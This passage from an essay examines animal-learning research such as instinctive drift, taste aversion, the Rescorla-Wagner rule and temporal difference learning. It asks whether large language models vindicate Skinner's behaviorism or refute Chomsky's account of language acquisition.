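### Animals that did not learn as expected

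Some of the most damaging evidence came from two of Skinner's former students, Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for zoos, television and department stores. By 1961 they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes what went wrong when they tried to train a raccoon to put coins in a metal box. The raccoon learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. When it had to deposit two coins to get food, it spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box.

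Pigs that had learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" did so eagerly at first. After weeks or months, they began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along the ground with their snouts and tossing them in the air. When the Brelands made a pig hungrier, it did this even more. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food for the day.

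If food strengthens the behavior it follows, actions that only delay the food should die out. The Brelands noticed that the new behavior resembled how each species gets food in nature, since pigs root in the ground and raccoons rub and wash their prey. They called the change instinctive drift. They blamed three unstated behaviorist assumptions: that an animal arrives at the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that any response is about equally easy to condition to any stimulus.

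The Brelands' evidence came from running a business, but in 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling ran a controlled experiment with rats to test the assumption that animals learn all associations with equal ease. Whenever a rat licked a spout, it got sweet water and set off a light and a noise. Garcia and Koelling then made some rats ill and gave others a shock to the feet. The rats that had been ill later avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and noise. The rats that had received shocks did the opposite.

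This reversal counts against two simpler explanations. If tastes were just easier to learn about, the rats that received shocks should also have avoided the sweet water more. If illness were just a stronger punishment, the rats that had been ill should also have avoided the light and noise more.

Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers thought the experiment had too many treatments and others thought it had too few. As Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, the experiment did have a real weakness because it had no control groups. Illness might make a rat wary of any unfamiliar taste, and a shock might make it wary of any unfamiliar light or sound, even if the rat had not associated the two.

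Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but soon wear off. They then gave rats a single trial in which either a taste or a light came before either illness or a shock. The next day, each rat received whichever punishment it had not yet had, so that all had experienced both. Days later, the rats almost completely avoided a taste that had come before illness or a light that had come before a shock. They showed no sign of having learned the other two pairings.

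These experiments refuted the assumption that an animal can link any stimulus to any outcome equally easily. They did not show that animals learn by some means other than association, because Garcia's rats had learned associations. They also did not contradict the passages King cites in which Skinner and other behaviorists accepted innate structure. The philosopher W. V. Quine described the behaviorist as "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate apparatus". But accepting innate structure in general is easier than predicting its specific effects, such as what a pig will do with a coin. The Brelands wrote that nothing in their background in behaviorism had prepared them for these failures.

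### What computers changed

Behaviorists had long complained that theories about expectations and mental maps were too vague to test. According to the psychologist Staddon, the digital computer removed much of the basis for this complaint because researchers could simulate such theories. For example, Guthrie objected that Tolman left the rat "buried in thought", with no account of how its map led it to act. A programmer who gives a simulated rat a map must also write the instructions that turn the map into movement. Anyone can then run the program and compare its errors with a real rat's.

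Staddon also blames Skinner, whose hostility to formal theory discouraged other behaviorists from developing any. They might have developed connectionism, which explains mental abilities by networks of simple connected units. Staddon considers it a natural next step from early behaviorism, but people outside the movement did most of the work on it. Language models descend from these networks. If Staddon is right, they now seem to revive a defeated theory partly because behaviorists left its most promising version for others to develop.

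### Learning from prediction errors

The best-known survivor of the behaviorist tradition is the rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Wagner had studied under Spence. In Hull's equation, each stimulus gains strength separately, according to how far its own association is from the maximum. Rescorla and Wagner replaced the strength of one stimulus with the total for all the stimuli present:

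ΔV = β(λ − ΣV)

As before, β is the learning rate and λ is the maximum associative strength that the outcome can support. ΣV is the sum of the associative strengths of all stimuli present on that trial, and λ − ΣV is the prediction error.

Suppose a rat has often heard a tone before getting food, so that the tone's association is 0.9. An experimenter now adds a light, which starts at zero. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the light gains

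0.2 × (1 − (0.9 + 0)) = 0.02

on its first trial. On its own, it would have gained 0.2, ten times as much. The tone already predicts the food, so the rat learns very little about the light. Psychologists call this blocking, and they had discovered it before Rescorla and Wagner explained it.

The rule also led to a stranger prediction. Suppose the rat learns about the tone and the light separately until each association reaches 1. The experimenter then presents them together, followed by the usual food. The total prediction is 2, so each association changes by 0.2 × (1 − 2) = −0.2. The rat should come to expect less from the tone and the light even though food follows them every time. Sharp reports that experiments confirmed this and many, but not all, of the rule's other predictions.

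Blocking refuted the old idea that two things become associated merely because they occur together. In modern theories of learning, "association" therefore means something more specific than a count of how often they do.

But the rule does not explain Garcia's result. In its original version, the learning rate is the product of one number for the stimulus and one for the outcome. If the number for tastes is higher than the number for lights, rats should learn faster about tastes whether the outcome is illness or a shock. To fit Garcia's result, the rule needs a separate learning rate for each pairing, and those rates have to come from outside the rule, such as from the history of the species.

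Computer scientists later extended the rule to sequences of events. In their version, called temporal difference learning, the error at each step is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is any reward received, V is the prediction of future reward, and γ discounts rewards that come later. A signal that reliably comes before food then produces an error of its own, because it suddenly raises the prediction. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys' brains and found a similar pattern. The cells responded to unexpected juice. Once a monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they responded to the signal instead, and if the juice failed to arrive, their activity dropped at the moment it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed in 1997 that these cells report the prediction error.

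Next-token training uses an error of the same form. If a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.1 after "The cat is on the", and "mat" comes next, the training program raises the score for "mat" in proportion to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the model gave "floor" a probability of 0.3, the program lowers the score for "floor" in proportion to 0.3. The program then works backward through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error. The Rescorla-Wagner rule has no such step, because it connects each stimulus directly to the outcome.

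Sharp thinks networks of this kind settled the dispute between associationists and cognitive psychologists by building complex abilities out of simple connections. The networks at least showed that accepting learning by error correction doesn't require denying that it produces maps or rules. Behaviorists' other work has also continued. Roediger (2004), in *What Happened to Behaviorism*, doubted that the movement had disappeared, and King cites a count of 369 empirical studies of Skinner's categories of speech between 2004 and 2016.

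### Claims that language models prove Skinner right

The preprint *Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner’s Approach to Language?* answers largely in Skinner's favor. It argues that language models show that a system can learn language from experience, and that reinforcement plays a crucial part.

The point about experience is right, but the point about reinforcement depends on what the word means. GPT-3 wrote fluent English in 2020 after next-token training alone, before OpenAI trained it on people's ratings of its answers. It therefore became fluent without reinforcement in the sense that applied to Skinner's rats, where reinforcement follows the learner's own response. Reinforcement was crucial only if the word also covers next-token training, but that departs from Skinner's sense and so is open to the objection Chomsky raised about Skinner's terms. Reinforcement has played a larger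 part in what models have learned since, such as working through a problem step by step.

The psychologist Howard Gardner has also changed his mind about Skinner. As a student in the 1960s, he sided with Chomsky. Skinner, later his neighbor, used to tell him he would one day "see through all this cognitive baloney". In *Could B.F. Skinner—the archetypical behaviorist psychologist—have been right*, Gardner (2026) writes that Skinner may have been half right, because AI reaches much the same conclusions as educated people by learning from examples, without any faculties that evolved for the purpose.

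Gardner printed a reply from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who distinguishes Skinner's theory of learning by association from his refusal to explain behavior by mental processes. Pinker grants that language models lend some support to the theory of learning, but he denies that they are stimulus-response machines, because so much happens between input and output. The models count against Skinner's refusal, since the most successful explanations of their behavior, such as the account of how a small network adds on a 113-hour clock, describe internal processes of the kind he wanted psychologists to do without.

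### Whether general learning can produce fluent language

Chomsky and his followers hold that children are born with knowledge or constraints specific to grammar, often called universal grammar. Their main argument is that children know things their experience could not have taught them. English speakers turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front: "Is the man who is tall happy?" A child who had heard only simpler questions might conclude that the first "is" moves, which would give "Is the man who tall is happy?" Children do not seem to try this rule, so Chomsky concluded that something innate prevents it.

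Researchers disagree about how much evidence children get. King describes an estimate by Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz that a child hears about 7,500 relevant sentences by the age of three, or seven a day. They based it partly on back issues of the *Wall Street Journal*, which may not represent the speech toddlers hear. Geoffrey Sampson searched a collection that included conversations between parents and children, and put the figure at about one sentence every ten days, or about 110 in three years. Other researchers built mathematical models that could learn the question rule from this little evidence, but Chomsky and his colleagues replied that the rule was only a simple illustration and that harder cases remain.

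In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi argues that language models have made this whole approach obsolete. Their designers built in no grammar rules, yet the models use embedded clauses, pronouns and agreement with few errors. He asked ChatGPT to explain how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier, and it wrote a coherent story. A Google search found no match for the text after the story's first sentence. He also cites studies that found structures resembling a linguist's sentence diagrams in the activity of trained models.

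Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, object that these networks are not blank slates and that "ignorance of bias does not imply absence of bias." They describe an experiment in which researchers trained several kinds of network on a few examples that fitted two rules equally well, one based on the order of the items and the other on how they were grouped. Transformers chose the grouping rule, while some other networks chose the order rule. The examples could not have caused this difference, so it must have come from how each network was built.

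Kodner and colleagues also cite mathematical results showing that no program can learn every computable language from every possible sample of it with a realistic amount of time and data. A learner that succeeds must therefore be limited in which languages it can learn, or have unusually helpful data, or have far more data than a child gets. They ask what such limits could be, if not some form of universal grammar.

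The mathematics does not require a learner's built-in biases to be specific to language. A preference for grouping, for example, might help with music or planning as much as with sentences. If every built-in bias counts as universal grammar, then even Skinner and Quine believed in universal grammar, and nobody ever opposed it. Piantadosi therefore offers good evidence against the claim that only a learner with built-in grammatical rules could become fluent, but does not show that a learner without any biases could.

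### Whether children learn the same way

According to Kodner and colleagues, a child hears at most about ten million words a year. At that rate, a child would need about 30,000 years to hear the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 trained on. Yet children follow most of the rules of their parents' grammar by age three or four.

Gardner suggests that children need less language than models do because adults speak to them in simple, exaggerated sentences and in helpful situations. Pinker doubts that this fully explains the difference, since adults in many cultures do not speak to children this way, and many children learn from one another. King adds that children connect words with what they see and touch, whereas a language model trained only on text cannot. He concludes that people and models must rely on different underlying abilities.

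That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Two students can use the same method even if one needs a thousand times as many examples, perhaps because the other started with better assumptions. But because of the gap, a model's fluency isn't evidence that its method would work for a child. To test whether it would, researchers have trained models on about as much language as a child hears, using as few as five million words of speech to children. Some reported good results on tests of grammar. Kodner and colleagues think many of these tests are too easy, because a model can often pick the grammatical sentence by accidental features of the wording. They also point out that 100 million words, the amount used in one well-known competition, is about three times what a child has heard when many of the tested constructions first appear.

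Piantadosi has another reason for thinking that the models are relevant to human language, which is that he regards them as scientific theories. Suppose a physicist does not know whether gravity weakens with distance, r, or with the square of distance. She could write both possibilities into one equation:

F = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

She then finds the value of α that best fits her measurements. If it is close to 0, the square law is right, and if it is close to 1, the other law is. By fitting one number, she has chosen between two theories. Piantadosi argues that training a language model does the same with billions of numbers, which together can express an enormous range of theories of language. The trained model is the theory that fits best, though it may take years to work out what that theory is.

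Kodner and colleagues reply that a theory has to explain as well as predict, and that we learn only as much about language from these models as we learn about birds from airplanes. Piantadosi's equation shows why the objection has force. The physicist knew what each value of α would mean before she measured it, but nobody knows this about a language model's weights. The small network that learned clock addition explained nothing about addition until Nanda and colleagues worked out its method. The physicist also measured gravity, the thing she wanted to explain. Developers fit language models to text rather than to what children hear, say and get wrong at each age, so even the best theory of that text could be a poor theory of the people who wrote it.

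Patterns that recur across the world's languages provide another test. For example, no known language has a word like "every" or "most" that would make "___ dogs bark" mean that there are more dogs than barking things, although the verb "outnumber" can express the same idea. Many linguists think such gaps reflect what children can easily learn. If so, a model that learns as children do should struggle with languages that break these patterns.

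Tests of impossible languages, which are unlike any that people speak, showed that language models often learn them as well as natural ones. This is some evidence that the models don't learn as children do, but it is limited because nobody has raised a child on an impossible language. Children might be able to learn some of these languages, even though speakers have found no use for them. The tests have no bearing on whether the models are fluent in English, since a learner that can master both kinds of language is, if anything, more general than one that can master only natural ones.

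### Whether the result is a set of stimulus-response links

Even if a model became fluent from as few words as a child hears, we would still not know what it had learned. Under the same general training program, the clock-addition network first memorized its sums and later used a rule, so knowing how a system learns is not enough to tell whether it is memorizing or using a rule.

Pinker's argument from the models' inner layers does not settle the question by itself, because a network can use many layers to store a list. Researchers have to find out what the layers do, and the answer has varied. The Othello model kept a record of the board, while Llama 3 did arithmetic with thousands of narrow rules, which are somewhat closer to what Hull had in mind.

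How children learn does not settle it either. Even if they acquire language through general learning from a few million words a year, they might end up with a grammar, many learned links, or some of each. Innate structure would not rule out stimulus-response links, because some of those links are themselves innate. For example, a newborn turns its head toward a touch on the cheek, which helps it find the breast.
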